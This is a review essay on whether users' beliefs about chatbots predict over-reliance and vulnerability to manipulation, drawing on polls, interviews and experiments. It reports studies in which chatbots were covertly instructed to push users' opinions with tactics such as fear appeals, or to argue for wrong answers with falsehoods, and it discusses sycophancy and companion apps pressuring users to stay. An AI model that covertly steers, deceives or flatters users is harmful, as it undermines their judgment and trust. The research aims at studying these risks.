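# Do Users' Mental Models of Chatbots Predict Their Vulnerability to Manipulation?

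## Mental models, reliance and manipulation: the terms and the tests

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that developers train first to predict the next piece of text and then to be helpful. Users form working beliefs about what a chatbot is, how it produces its behaviour and what it will do next. Psychologists call such a set of beliefs a mental model. One user treats the chatbot as a search engine that talks, another as a well-read assistant, another as a friend.

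Chatbots make mistakes, tend to agree with their users and can change people's opinions. People who understand the technology may be harder to mislead, but that depends a good deal on which belief about chatbots and which harm one means, and on what counts as evidence.

### What a mental model is

Donald Norman's *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983) reports his observations of people thinking aloud as they solved arithmetic problems on pocket calculators. He distinguished between the device itself, t, the accurate account of it that an engineer or teacher would give, C(t), and the model in the user's head, M(t). Researchers never observe M(t), so they reconstruct it from what users say and do. Norman labelled this reconstruction C(M(t)). A questionnaire about chatbots also yields a C(M(t)), an estimate of users' beliefs that may differ from the beliefs they act on.

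Norman holds that a mental model must be workable but need not be accurate. People predict what a device will do by "running" their model of it mentally, which they do rather badly. He found that their models were incomplete and unstable and lacked clear boundaries, so people who owned several calculators mixed up the features. They also pressed the CLEAR button several times on machines that needed no clearing, and some admitted they knew this was unnecessary. An extra press takes almost no effort and saves them from remembering which machines need clearing.

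Both findings plausibly carry over. Chatbot users also confuse one device with another, for instance when they assume that a chatbot looked up an answer it composed. Norman's users took needless precautions with the CLEAR button because these took little effort. Checking a chatbot's answer against another source takes more, so the same wish to save effort should lead people to skip it, including people whose beliefs about the chatbot give them reason to check.

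*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) gives a short version of C(t) for chatbots. Training first adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) on a vast body of text until the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well. Developers then train it on example answers and human ratings, which changes the same weights and makes the kind of answer that raters prefer more likely. When a user asks something, the model uses the conversation so far to give every possible next token a probability; the software picks one, appends it and repeats. The weights stay fixed during use. The product around the model may also add the operator's hidden instructions, web search results, output from other tools and stored notes about the user to the text that the model continues.

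Lin focuses mainly on folk theories, the informal and often partial explanations that guide how people use a technology. One such theory, that a chatbot is "just autocomplete", describes the training objective correctly but is a poor guide to the product's abilities. Lin's example is GeneGPT, a language model that still works by predicting tokens but is connected to genomics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genetics benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

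### Four beliefs about a chatbot

The example shows that a person can be right about the mechanism and wrong about the ability. A mental model of a chatbot splits into at least four beliefs, and each can be right or wrong on its own:

- how it works, for instance whether an answer comes from prediction or from a database;
- how able it is, and at which tasks;
- whether it has a mind, with reasoning, intentions or feelings of its own (believing so is called mind attribution);
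- whose interests it serves: the user's, the company's, or those of whoever wrote its instructions.

AI literacy is knowledge of AI and skill in using and judging it. It overlaps mostly with the beliefs about mechanism and ability, so researchers can't necessarily infer the other two kinds of belief from a high literacy score.

### The harms

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting AI advice that is wrong and under-reliance as rejecting advice that is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter test, counting over-reliance only when a person first answers correctly, then sees wrong advice and switches. The test leaves out people who would have been wrong without the advice. It also requires people to record an answer before they see the advice, which ordinary chatbot users seldom do, since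 many ask because they have no answer. When the person and the AI agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish over-reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is a state of mind. A person who distrusts a chatbot may still paste in its answer to save time, so a study that records only trust has not measured reliance.

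Emotional dependence means needing a chatbot for comfort or company so much that its absence causes distress or the chatbot displaces other relationships. Ibrahim and colleagues treat over-reliance as single misjudgments and dependence as a pattern that builds up with use. Dependence can develop even if the chatbot writes nothing false.

Persuasion is any change of attitude or belief that a message causes, whether the means are fair or unfair. Manipulation uses hidden, deceptive or exploitative means that the target would probably object to if they noticed them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons for the listener to weigh, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens the listener's ability to weigh them. Deception, which is deliberately causing a false belief,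 is a special case of manipulation. Emotional framing can also be manipulative because, as *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) notes, it can change a judgment without addressing the merits of the argument.

Philosophers disagree about how essential concealment is to manipulation, and the answer affects how much a better mental model could protect users. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. On this view, a user who notices a chatbot's influence can take it into account like any other, so noticing it ends the manipulation almost by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists cases that fit this definition badly, such as nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which are done openly. Susser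 and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts at concealment. That seems too quick, because a user may know exactly why a companion app pleads with them to stay online and stay anyway. A better mental model therefore seems to be a good defence against tricks, but it may not protect users from open pressure.

### Why an honest error is only a proxy

Few experiments manipulate participants in this sense. Researchers usually show people a chatbot's answers, some of them wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones they accept.

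Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong year for a treaty. Nobody chose the error, it serves no purpose, and a user can find it by checking a reference book. A manipulative message is aimed at an outcome. Whoever steers it can choose the moment and the weakness to exploit, and can use only true statements by leaving out those that point the other way, in which case a user who checks every fact will find nothing wrong. Whether manipulation requires intent is unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several positions on whether software can manipulate. Some theorists could drop the requirement of intent, others could keep it and deny that software manipulates, and others could blame a designer who took too little care. An honest error is far from these disputed cases because it has neither a motive nor a strategy behind it.

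Someone who accepts the wrong year is willing to take the chatbot's word, which a deceiver could exploit. Accepting the error is much weaker evidence of how the same person would respond to flattery or attempts to make them feel guilty.

Shifts of opinion are a closer measure of vulnerability to manipulation, but they can result from fair influence as well as unfair. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants stated a position on a scale from 0 to 100, then either talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had covert instructions to push them one way, or read cards slanted in one direction. In half of the AI conditions, the researchers also instructed the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. In the conversations about public policy, such tactics appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies with that instruction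 and 8.8% without it. Yet on policy questions the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their beliefs, though both changed beliefs more often than the cards did. The researchers therefore count manipulation attempts and their effects as separate harms. They call their outcome "persuasive" efficacy because a change of opinion does not show whether fair or unfair means caused it.

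### Which belief could guard against which harm

Understanding how a chatbot works could protect people against invented facts. Someone who knows that the model may generate a reference rather than retrieve one has a reason to look it up. But this knowledge applies equally to genuine and fake references, so on its own it may make a person warier of every answer without showing which one to doubt.

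A belief about a chatbot's ability can be more useful if it is specific. A user who has learned that a chatbot is reliable on grammar but not on local bus times knows where to be careful. Overestimating a chatbot can lead to over-reliance, and underestimating it to under-reliance. Because models improve, a belief that was accurate last year may now be an underestimate.

Mind attribution is most obviously relevant to emotional dependence. A user who thinks the chatbot misses them has an extra reason to return. But people can presumably also grow attached to something they believe has no mind, so correcting the belief might change little. Researchers also cannot easily judge whether the belief is correct. Lin holds that LLMs have substantial competence but no unified intentions and no consciousness, and there is no agreed test for consciousness in machines.

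The belief about interests is the one that bears directly on manipulation. In the Gemini experiments, the chatbot's covert goal was in instructions that participants never saw. Understanding next-word prediction perfectly would not have helped them discover it, but participants who suspected that somebody had given the chatbot a goal might have asked what it was. The same belief could help users resist sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate the user regardless of the truth, if they realise that training on human ratings can reward agreement.

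These are arguments about what could happen, but *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) states that people's folk theories do mediate how susceptible they are. Some of its participants read a flattering reply as an attempt to persuade them, and others insisted that the system was merely predicting text. Such explanations alone cannot establish the paper's causal claim.

### Three strengths of evidence

The weakest relevant finding is a correlation. A survey might show that people who attribute a mind to chatbots also accept more wrong answers. The belief may cause the behaviour, or the people who hold it may know less about the subject of the questions. The behaviour may also have come first. Norman observed that mental models keep changing through use, and someone who has relied on a chatbot for months without problems could come to think of it as a thinking partner. A correlation can still help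 identify who is at risk, but it doesn't show that changing the belief would help.

Moderation is stronger. Here the researcher randomly assigns people to meet an influence, such as a wrong answer or a persuasive argument, and tests whether it moves holders of one belief less than holders of another. In a simple form,

outcome = a + b·T + g·B + m·(T × B),

where T is 1 for people who met the influence and 0 for the rest, and B is the strength of the belief. The coefficient b is the effect of the influence on someone with B = 0, and m is how much that effect changes with each unit of belief. If b is positive, a negative m means that the belief goes along with protection. Chance decided who met the influence, but not who held the belief, so education or temperament could still lie behind m. Timing matters as well. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants about their general trust in AI after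 the conversation, by which time the conversation itself could have altered it.

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that change the belief and measure the outcome. Researchers randomly give some people an explanation of how chatbots work, ideally give the others an equally long lesson on something else, and compare what both groups then do. This tests whether teaching helps. But the explanation may also frighten people or make them more attentive, so a better result need not come from the change in belief. If nothing improves, the explanation may have failed to change the belief. A good study therefore measures the belief as well as the behaviour.

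### Telling suspicion from skill

A lesson that makes people reject more of what an AI tells them, whether right or wrong, will reduce over-reliance even if it hasn't taught them to recognise errors. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues for separating how often people follow an AI from how well they distinguish between situations. Signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to notice something from their readiness to report it, provides a number for each.

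Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to cases in which a person's first answer differs from the AI's. Let H be the rate at which the person adopts correct advice and F the rate at which they adopt wrong advice. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a rate into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Discrimination, d', is 0 for someone who adopts right and wrong advice equally often, and rises as the gap between the two rates widens. The acceptance threshold, c, is negative for people inclined to accept advice of any quality and positive for people inclined to reject it.

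Imagine two users, Ana and Ben, who sometimes get advice from a chatbot that contradicts them. Ana adopts 84% of the correct advice (H) and 50% of the wrong advice (F), while Ben adopts 50% and 16%. Ana's d' is 1 − 0 = 1 and Ben's is 0 − (−1) = 1, so they are equally good at telling good advice from bad, but Ana's threshold for accepting it is lower (−0.5, against +0.5 for Ben). If Ben's rates were Ana's after a course on the dangers of chatbots, a study that counted accepted errors would show a fall from 50% to 16%, and the course would appear to have worked. If the course had taught her to spot errors, F could have fallen to 16% while H stayed at 84%, which would have raised her d' to 2.

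Whether Ben's caution pays depends on the chatbot. Berger and colleagues give a formula for the share of final answers that are right, assuming that the person and the AI err independently and that people keep an answer with which the AI agrees. With p for the person's own accuracy and q for the AI's, it is

pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH.

If the person alone is right 60% of the time and the chatbot 80%, Ana ends up right in 81% of cases and Ben in 74%. If the person is right 80% of the time and the chatbot 60%, Ana ends up right in 74% of cases and Ben in 81%. Suspicion helps when the source is less accurate than the person's own judgment, but it reduces accuracy when the source is better.

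Real people can behave more like Ben than Ana. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, mostly about the output of image and text classifiers rather than chatbots. They found that people adopted correct advice that contradicted them only 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. Making such people more suspicious would prevent some errors but could easily make their decisions worse overall.

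Both measures require a known correct answer. There is one for the date of a treaty or the diagnosis of a skin lesion, but not for whether to leave a partner or how to vote. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that over-reliance is hardest to detect on questions without a known answer, where it may also do the most damage.

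## What users believe chatbots are and how they work

Few users have to explain how a chatbot produces its answers, so researchers elicit their beliefs with drawing exercises, metaphors to complete, quizzes or rating scales. The results depend on the method. For example, Americans look badly informed when pollsters quiz them about databases and word prediction, but fairly realistic when asked whether chatbots make mistakes.

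### Drawings and interviews

In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 ChatGPT users in 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and had them draw what happens between a message and its reply. Eight pictured a "super searcher", which looks up keywords on the internet or in a database and combines what it finds. One of the eight assumed that human staff helped with the replies. Six, all with technical backgrounds, described what the researchers call a "stochastic parrot", a single trained model that generates each word in turn from the user's message and the words already written. Four others saw the process as more or less magic, with a message going in and a reply coming out. The researchers did not place the remaining participant in any of these groups.

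One woman in the magic group said, "I just use it. I mean, I never thought about that before." The interview required a drawing, so she made one, and the study treated it as her mental model, but she may never have relied on anything like it while using ChatGPT. With only nineteen interviews, the study also can't show how common each belief is.

The participants also disagreed about what happens to their messages afterwards. Ten believed the company trains ChatGPT on them. Eight thought the messages only helped it judge whether an answer had been good, and they found it harder to imagine a model memorising a personal detail and repeating it to a stranger. Only three participants raised this risk themselves. When the interviewers explained it to the other 16, four became noticeably more worried, and three of those four said they might share less in future. Many of the rest felt they had never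 told ChatGPT anything sensitive, so they may have had little reason to worry.

Chatbots have since become connected to other services. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, asked 21 people in the United States to go through the steps of booking a New York hotel twice, once with Google's Gemini, which used Google Hotels, and once with ChatGPT, which used a plug-in (an add-on) from the travel site Expedia. The participants then drew where their data went. For Gemini they produced four kinds of picture:

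- Nine drew an agent that passes the request straight to the hotel service.
- Four drew a key player that handles the booking itself and exchanges data with Google. Their trust in Google did not extend to Gemini.
- Four drew a medium, a window through which Google receives the request and does the work.
- Four treated Gemini and Google as one and the same.

All 21 participants drew ChatGPT itself and left OpenAI, the company that makes it, out of the flow of data. This omission is relevant to manipulation because someone who leaves the company out has no obvious reason to ask what it wants. But participants were asked to trace a hotel booking with Expedia's logo on the screen. They might well have named OpenAI if the interviewers had asked who decides how ChatGPT behaves.

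Twenty of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, and only five had them about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues connect this to participants' simpler picture of ChatGPT, but their table gives some reason for doubt. Of the nine participants who drew the agent for both products, eight worried about Gemini and three about ChatGPT. These nine pictured the data flow the same way both times, so something else must have made the difference, perhaps Google's reputation or the fact that Gemini appeared to complete the booking while ChatGPT gave them a link.

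### Polls about the mechanism

The search model was the most common choice in a representative poll of 2,301 American adults, conducted in August 2025 by the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research. Mishra (2026) analysed the published data in *How do people think AI works?* Asked what a chatbot does when it responds to a question, 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database". Only 28% chose the correct option, guessing the next words from learned patterns. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer.

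A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so some of the 28% who answered correctly presumably guessed. Regular users did no better (27%), which suggests that using a chatbot teaches people little about how it works, perhaps because an answer from a database and a generated answer look the same on the screen.

The poll also asked what it means for an AI to "hallucinate". About half (51%) knew that it means making things up, while 21% took the word literally and thought the AI creates images in its mind. People appear better informed when a question avoids jargon. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) presents a representative US survey of 1,503 people from May 2025, in which 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Many people evidently know that chatbots make mistakes but don't know the term for it or the reason.

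Vocabulary is generally a poor measure of understanding. In April 2026, YouGov found that 34% of Americans, and 41% of daily AI users, could identify what "LLM" means. A person can fail that question and still have a sound idea of when to distrust a chatbot. In interviews in the United States and India, people described chatbots as "thinking" and "reading", which CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* attributes to their lack of other words for what the software does. Such language alone is weak evidence that they believe chatbots have minds.

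Another weakness of quizzes is that the right answer can depend on whether a question is about the model or the chatbot built on it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) includes a short comprehension test for people who have just received an explanation of LLMs. One item asks how LLMs generate text and counts "by using search engines" as wrong. That is fair for the model itself, but a user whose chatbot displays web links under every reply has seen it search and could reasonably choose that option. The test also has a true-or-false item on whether LLMs need a lot of data to learn, which people would have a 50% chance of getting right by guessing.

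### Beliefs about ability

US adults are divided over whether AI is accurate. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 of them in the spring how much they trust AI to provide accurate information, 47% said a great deal or a fair amount and 45% said not much or not at all. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) found more confidence in Britain in December 2025, when 67% of 2,002 adults trusted chatbots at least "somewhat" on health and 71% on public services. The British sample came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies, and 93% of it had already used a chatbot. This probably accounts for part of the gap, since the odds of trusting chatbots were more than three times as high among weekly users as among other people. The data cannot show whether using chatbots leads people to trust them or the reverse.

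People do distinguish between tasks. In the American poll, 47% thought AI was better than professionals at translation and 19% thought it was worse, while for therapy 10% thought it was better and 55% thought it was worse.

Such polls are noisy partly because respondents take "AI" to mean different things. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked 5,119 US adults which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten mentioned chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, 7% images and videos, and 3% search engines. A respondent who rates "AI" as untrustworthy may therefore be thinking of faked videos rather than chatbots.

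### Metaphors

An open question lets people describe AI without being steered by the researcher's categories. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked about a thousand Americans a month, from May 2023 to August 2024, to complete the phrase "AI is like". They collected 11,790 usable metaphors, grouped them by meaning with software, and then merged the groups by hand into 20 dominant metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a friend, a thief and a god.

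They also scored how human each metaphor makes AI sound. To do so they replaced the word "AI" in the sentence with a blank, and had a language model estimate the probability of different pronouns in its place:

A = log [ P(he or she) / P(it) ].

If the model gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 0.6 and "it" a probability of 0.2, the ratio is 3 and A is about 1.1. A positive score means the sentence reads as if it were about a person. "AI is a teacher" scores above zero because English speakers rarely call a teacher "it".

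On this measure, human-likeness rose by 34% over the period, and warmth, which was scored differently, rose by 41%. The metaphors and their scores together explained about 21% of the variation in trust and 18% of the variation in willingness to use AI. This is a respectable correlation for a single phrase, but it does not show that the metaphor causes the trust. The pattern also did not hold across groups, since women described AI as more human-like than men did but trusted it less.

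The score is a less certain measure of belief. Somebody who compares AI to a teacher may mean only that it explains things well. Somebody who writes "AI is like a brain" could be convinced that AI thinks, but the metaphor would presumably score as non-human because a brain is an "it". People were also asked for a metaphor for how AI works but told that accuracy did not matter, which adds to the ambiguity.

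### Does it have a mind?

Researchers have given nearly opposite summaries of a 2024 survey by Colombatto and Fleming on whether people think ChatGPT is conscious. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) cites the survey as finding that most participants called ChatGPT conscious. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, cite it among studies in which people were sceptical about current AI but did not rule out conscious AI in the future. Both summaries can be right if most participants gave ChatGPT a small chance of being conscious.

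Dreksler and colleagues' own survey shows how the same result can be reported in very different ways. In May 2024 they questioned a representative sample of 825 US adults, as well as 582 AI researchers. Some respondents estimated the probability that AI systems already had subjective experience, meaning that they perceive and feel things from their own point of view. The median was 5% for the public and 1% for the researchers. Since at least half of the public answered 5% or more, one could truthfully report either that most Americans think AI may already be conscious or that the typical American thinks it very unlikely. The public's mean was 16%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. If attributing a mind to AI makes people vulnerable to manipulation, this minority matters more than the median.

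The same survey may help explain where such beliefs come from. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to match humans as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. The survey found no such majority among AI researchers for any task on its list. People who reason as the public did can respond to good advice from a chatbot by concluding either that it has subjective experience or that the advice was worse than it seemed.

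Milder questions draw more positive answers. When Enock and Margetts asked weekly users how human-like their conversations with chatbots feel, 12% said not at all, 45% slightly, 36% moderately and 5% completely. But a conversation can feel human even to someone who is certain that the chatbot is not conscious.

It is better to ask about each capacity separately, since a user may believe that a chatbot reasons without believing that it cares. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) gave 1,000 Americans who use AI for emotional or social purposes separate statements about reasoning, moral judgment and concern for the user's well-being. Such users made up 27% of the internet-using adults they screened, so their answers don't represent the whole public. Another statement, that AI "learns from its encounters with me", is hard to score as right or wrong, because the model's weights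 stay fixed but the product may keep notes about the user.

### Six misconceptions

Confusion about memory is one of the six misconceptions in Lin's taxonomy. The taxonomy is based on conceptual argument and published examples, and it includes no estimate of how many people hold each view. Each misconception is partly true and becomes harmful when people treat it as the whole truth.

Some users wrongly believe that a chatbot learns from every chat, and others wrongly believe that it forgets everything. Lin distinguishes between what the model's weights retain from training, what is in the current conversation, and what the product stores elsewhere. A participant in Zhang and colleagues' study thought that ChatGPT had built a personal model of her because its answers improved as a conversation went on. It probably just had more of the conversation to work from. Her mistake leads users to trust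 too much in what the chatbot knows about them. Users who think it forgets everything may confide things that a company then keeps.

GeneGPT's results count against the slogan "just autocomplete", which invites people to dismiss a system because of how developers trained it. A model learns a whole range of possible continuations, and the prompt and the product's settings determine which of them appear. The related idea that a chatbot returns the average of the internet is therefore wrong. Many replies are bland largely because of a product choice, and Lin worries that people will think the blandness is inevitable. Users could also mistake a reply for the consensus view, when a slightly different prompt would have produced a different one.

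Another belief is that chatbots copy their answers from memorised text. They sometimes do, especially with famous passages, but most replies recombine patterns from many sources. This may be the most dangerous of the six beliefs for over-reliance, because it implies that somebody once wrote whatever the chatbot produces, including invented references.

The fifth misconception, which many people hold, is that the training that makes a model helpful and polite is a removable filter over a neutral core. This training changes the model's weights, and the model wasn't neutral before it, because the text it first learned from had omissions and slants. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In the official app, separate software interrupts or overwrites replies on topics such as the Tiananmen protests, but part of the censorship is in the weights, and outside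 groups had to retrain or edit the model to remove that part. Someone who believes in a neutral core might take an "uncensored" chatbot's output for the plain truth, even though whoever retrained it also chose what it should learn.

The last pair of misconceptions is that LLMs think like humans and that they understand nothing. People who hold the first view take fluent writing as evidence of beliefs and feelings, while those who hold the second underestimate what the system can do. Lin recommends asking which tasks a system performs reliably. This works well for judging ability but is unlikely to satisfy someone who wants to know whether their companion chatbot is fond of them.

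### Is "it only predicts the next word" good enough?

Next-word prediction was the correct answer in the Searchlight poll, and it is still how the model at the centre of a chatbot works. But it is now a rather incomplete description of the whole product, and a user who relies on it could draw several comforting conclusions that don't follow.

A company can use a chatbot to influence users even if the chatbot only predicts words and has no goals of its own. If the company gives the model hidden instructions to sell a subscription, the likely next words are those of a salesperson. Users who think of a chatbot as a predictor can miss this and wrongly conclude that nobody is trying to influence them.

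As Lin describes, the software around a chatbot can treat some of the model's output as commands and carry them out, so a series of predictions may result in a hotel booking. Users who are reassured by the false belief that a chatbot can only talk may too readily give it access to an email account or a credit card.

The slogan also suggests that chatbots guess, and so make frequent, obvious errors. With good sources and tools, errors can become rare enough that people stop looking for them. Lin cites PaperQA2, which finds and reads scientific papers before it answers. On questions about the scientific literature, it reached 85.2% precision, compared with 73.8% for PhD-level experts who had internet access and up to a week for each set of questions. Someone who expects such a system to guess clumsily will either ignore good answers or, after seeing enough of them, drop the slogan and have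 no other explanation of how the system works.

The "super searcher" mental model of 2023 has become partly accurate. Many chatbots now look for keywords, fetch pages and combine what they find, much as Zhang and colleagues' participants drew it. On a benchmark of factual questions, searching raised the accuracy of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, by between 32.6% and 49.0%. But the chatbot still composes the answer after the search, which this mental model leaves out. It can misreport a page or add a detail that appears in none of them, and the links beneath the reply make it look as if someone had checked.

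A better model would be that a chatbot continues a text written partly by the user, partly by the company and partly by various websites, and that the continuation may set off actions. This model is longer than the slogan and harder to remember, and its details differ between products and change with updates. Norman's calculator users mixed up the features of just a few pocket devices. It may be more realistic to hope that users learn to ask a few questions about the chatbot they are using, such as what text it has been given, who gave it instructions and what it can do on their behalf.

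## How beliefs about ability and mind relate to accepting wrong answers

People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they can seldom judge a reply by its content. Instead, they judge it by how fluent, long and confident it is, and by what they believe about chatbots. Someone who overestimates the accuracy of a reply has little reason to reject it when it is wrong.

### What people read into an answer

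In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans questions, each with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answers to multiple-choice exam questions came from two older models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2, and the answers to trivia questions came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers also obtained the probability that the model assigned to its answer, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, they took it from the model's probabilities for the tokens A, B, C and D.

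The participants' ratings and the model's probabilities are both forecasts, and a forecast can be good in two ways. It is well calibrated if the answers rated at 80% turn out to be right 80% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues sorted the forecasts into bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of forecasts in bin m, N is the total number, confₘ is the average confidence in the bin and accₘ is the share of its answers that were right. Lower is better. A forecast also discriminates well if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The measure of this, called AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Someone who gives every answer a 55% chance, when the model is right 55% of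 the time, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6 on discrimination (telling right answers from wrong ones) for all three models. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey. Participants were also less well calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions they were mostly overconfident. This result depends partly on the choice of questions, because the researchers picked many on which the models were unsure, and the models therefore got only 50% to 63% right. A participant who expected better may have had a fair idea of how the models usually performed.

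In a second experiment, the explanations came in three lengths, and each opened with a statement that the model was not sure, somewhat sure or sure. Participants gave higher ratings when the stated confidence was higher and when the explanation was longer. However, their discrimination was no better with long explanations (0.54) than with only the answer and the model's certainty (0.57). All versions used the same questions, so the length itself must have raised the ratings. Anyone who writes a chatbot's instructions could exploit this, since a model can write at length about a false answer as easily as about a true one.

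Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. To simulate a chatbot whose wording matched its internal confidence, the researchers kept only the responses to explanations whose wording happened to fit. Calibration and discrimination improved, but the participants' own answers were no more accurate. Most people who doubt an answer about colliding carts would still have to look up the right one.

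### An assistant that is always wrong

Regular users could learn from experience how far to trust their chatbot. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people do. American students first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI advisor, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for one option as persuasively as it could and allowed to state falsehoods. The advisor argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions, and always contradicted the student on the fifth.

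The 123 students in the first experiment learned the right answer after each conversation. The 128 in the second did not, and the 420 in the third were randomly assigned to learn it or not. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about. In the third, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so adopting the advisor's answer meant giving up a correct one. The table shows the share of students who adopted the advisor's answer.

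| Fifth question | Feedback after each answer | Advisor right four times before | Advisor wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student sure and correct (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student sure and correct (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

The advisor's record mattered only to students who had feedback. Without feedback, students found an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row about as persuasive as one that had been right four times in a row (the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance).

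Even with feedback, students were less wary than they could have been. When there are only two options, an advisor that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because students can pick the option it didn't recommend. Yet 61% of the unsure students followed an advisor they had just seen fail four times. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure the students had been.

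Students were randomly assigned to see a particular advisor's record, so with feedback these experiments come close to the strongest kind of evidence, a change in belief followed by a change in behaviour. In the first experiment, students rated the always-wrong advisor 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and the always-right one 4.1. In the second, without feedback, they followed both equally, even though they estimated that the always-right advisor had made fewer mistakes (3.0 on a seven-point scale, against 4.0 for the always-wrong one). These estimates suggest they noticed a difference, but they gave them at the end and could have based them on how often they had ended up disagreeing with the advisor.

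The advisor misled students deliberately, so this study is closer to manipulation than most research on over-reliance. Students who received feedback learned that the advisor was unreliable but not why. They rated "made errors" and "was instructed to argue for an incorrect answer" as almost equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7 for the always-wrong advisor). They had a more accurate view of its ability but were still guessing whose interests it served. A user who mistakes deliberate steering for honest error might reasonably keep trusting the chatbot on other subjects, where it could also be steering them.

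Most of the advisor's influence seems to have come from its arguments rather than from a prior belief that AI is accurate. In the third experiment, some students received only a one-line hint with "The LLM Assistant says" and the answer, which gave them no reason to accept the answer except the reputation of its source. Of these students, 17% adopted the answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with other participants as advisors. When the advisor disagreed with them on the first question, 83% of people adopted GPT-5's answer and 50% adopted the human's. This gap could reflect beliefs about AI, since nearly all of those who had talked to GPT-5 later identified it as an AI. It could also reflect message length, since GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisors' and Steyvers and colleagues had found that length alone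 raises confidence.

Knowledge of the subject gave some protection. Jones and colleagues pooled the four experiments and estimated that an AI arguing for a wrong answer would persuade 82% of people who were right and 50% confident, but only 60% of those who were right and 90% confident. But confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has this protection, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

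The students had no money at stake and held only five short conversations, far fewer than a regular user has. People with more at stake may learn faster. But for many everyday questions, users never get feedback as prompt and clear as the experimenters gave.

### Intelligence and feelings

People distinguish between believing that a chatbot is clever and believing that it feels something, although both beliefs make it seem more like a person. *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, a conference poster (Stone, 2025), reports that 529 people rated ChatGPT's capacity for thinking above that of infants, animals and robots, but not above that of adults. They rated its capacity for experience below that of everything else they were asked about except robots.

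An experiment that makes a chatbot seem more human can change people's beliefs about both its ability and its mind. Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, had 2,165 Americans use a simulated chatbot that answered either in text alone or in text and speech. A voice may suggest competence, warmth or an inner life, so a difference in trust between the two groups would not show which belief caused it.

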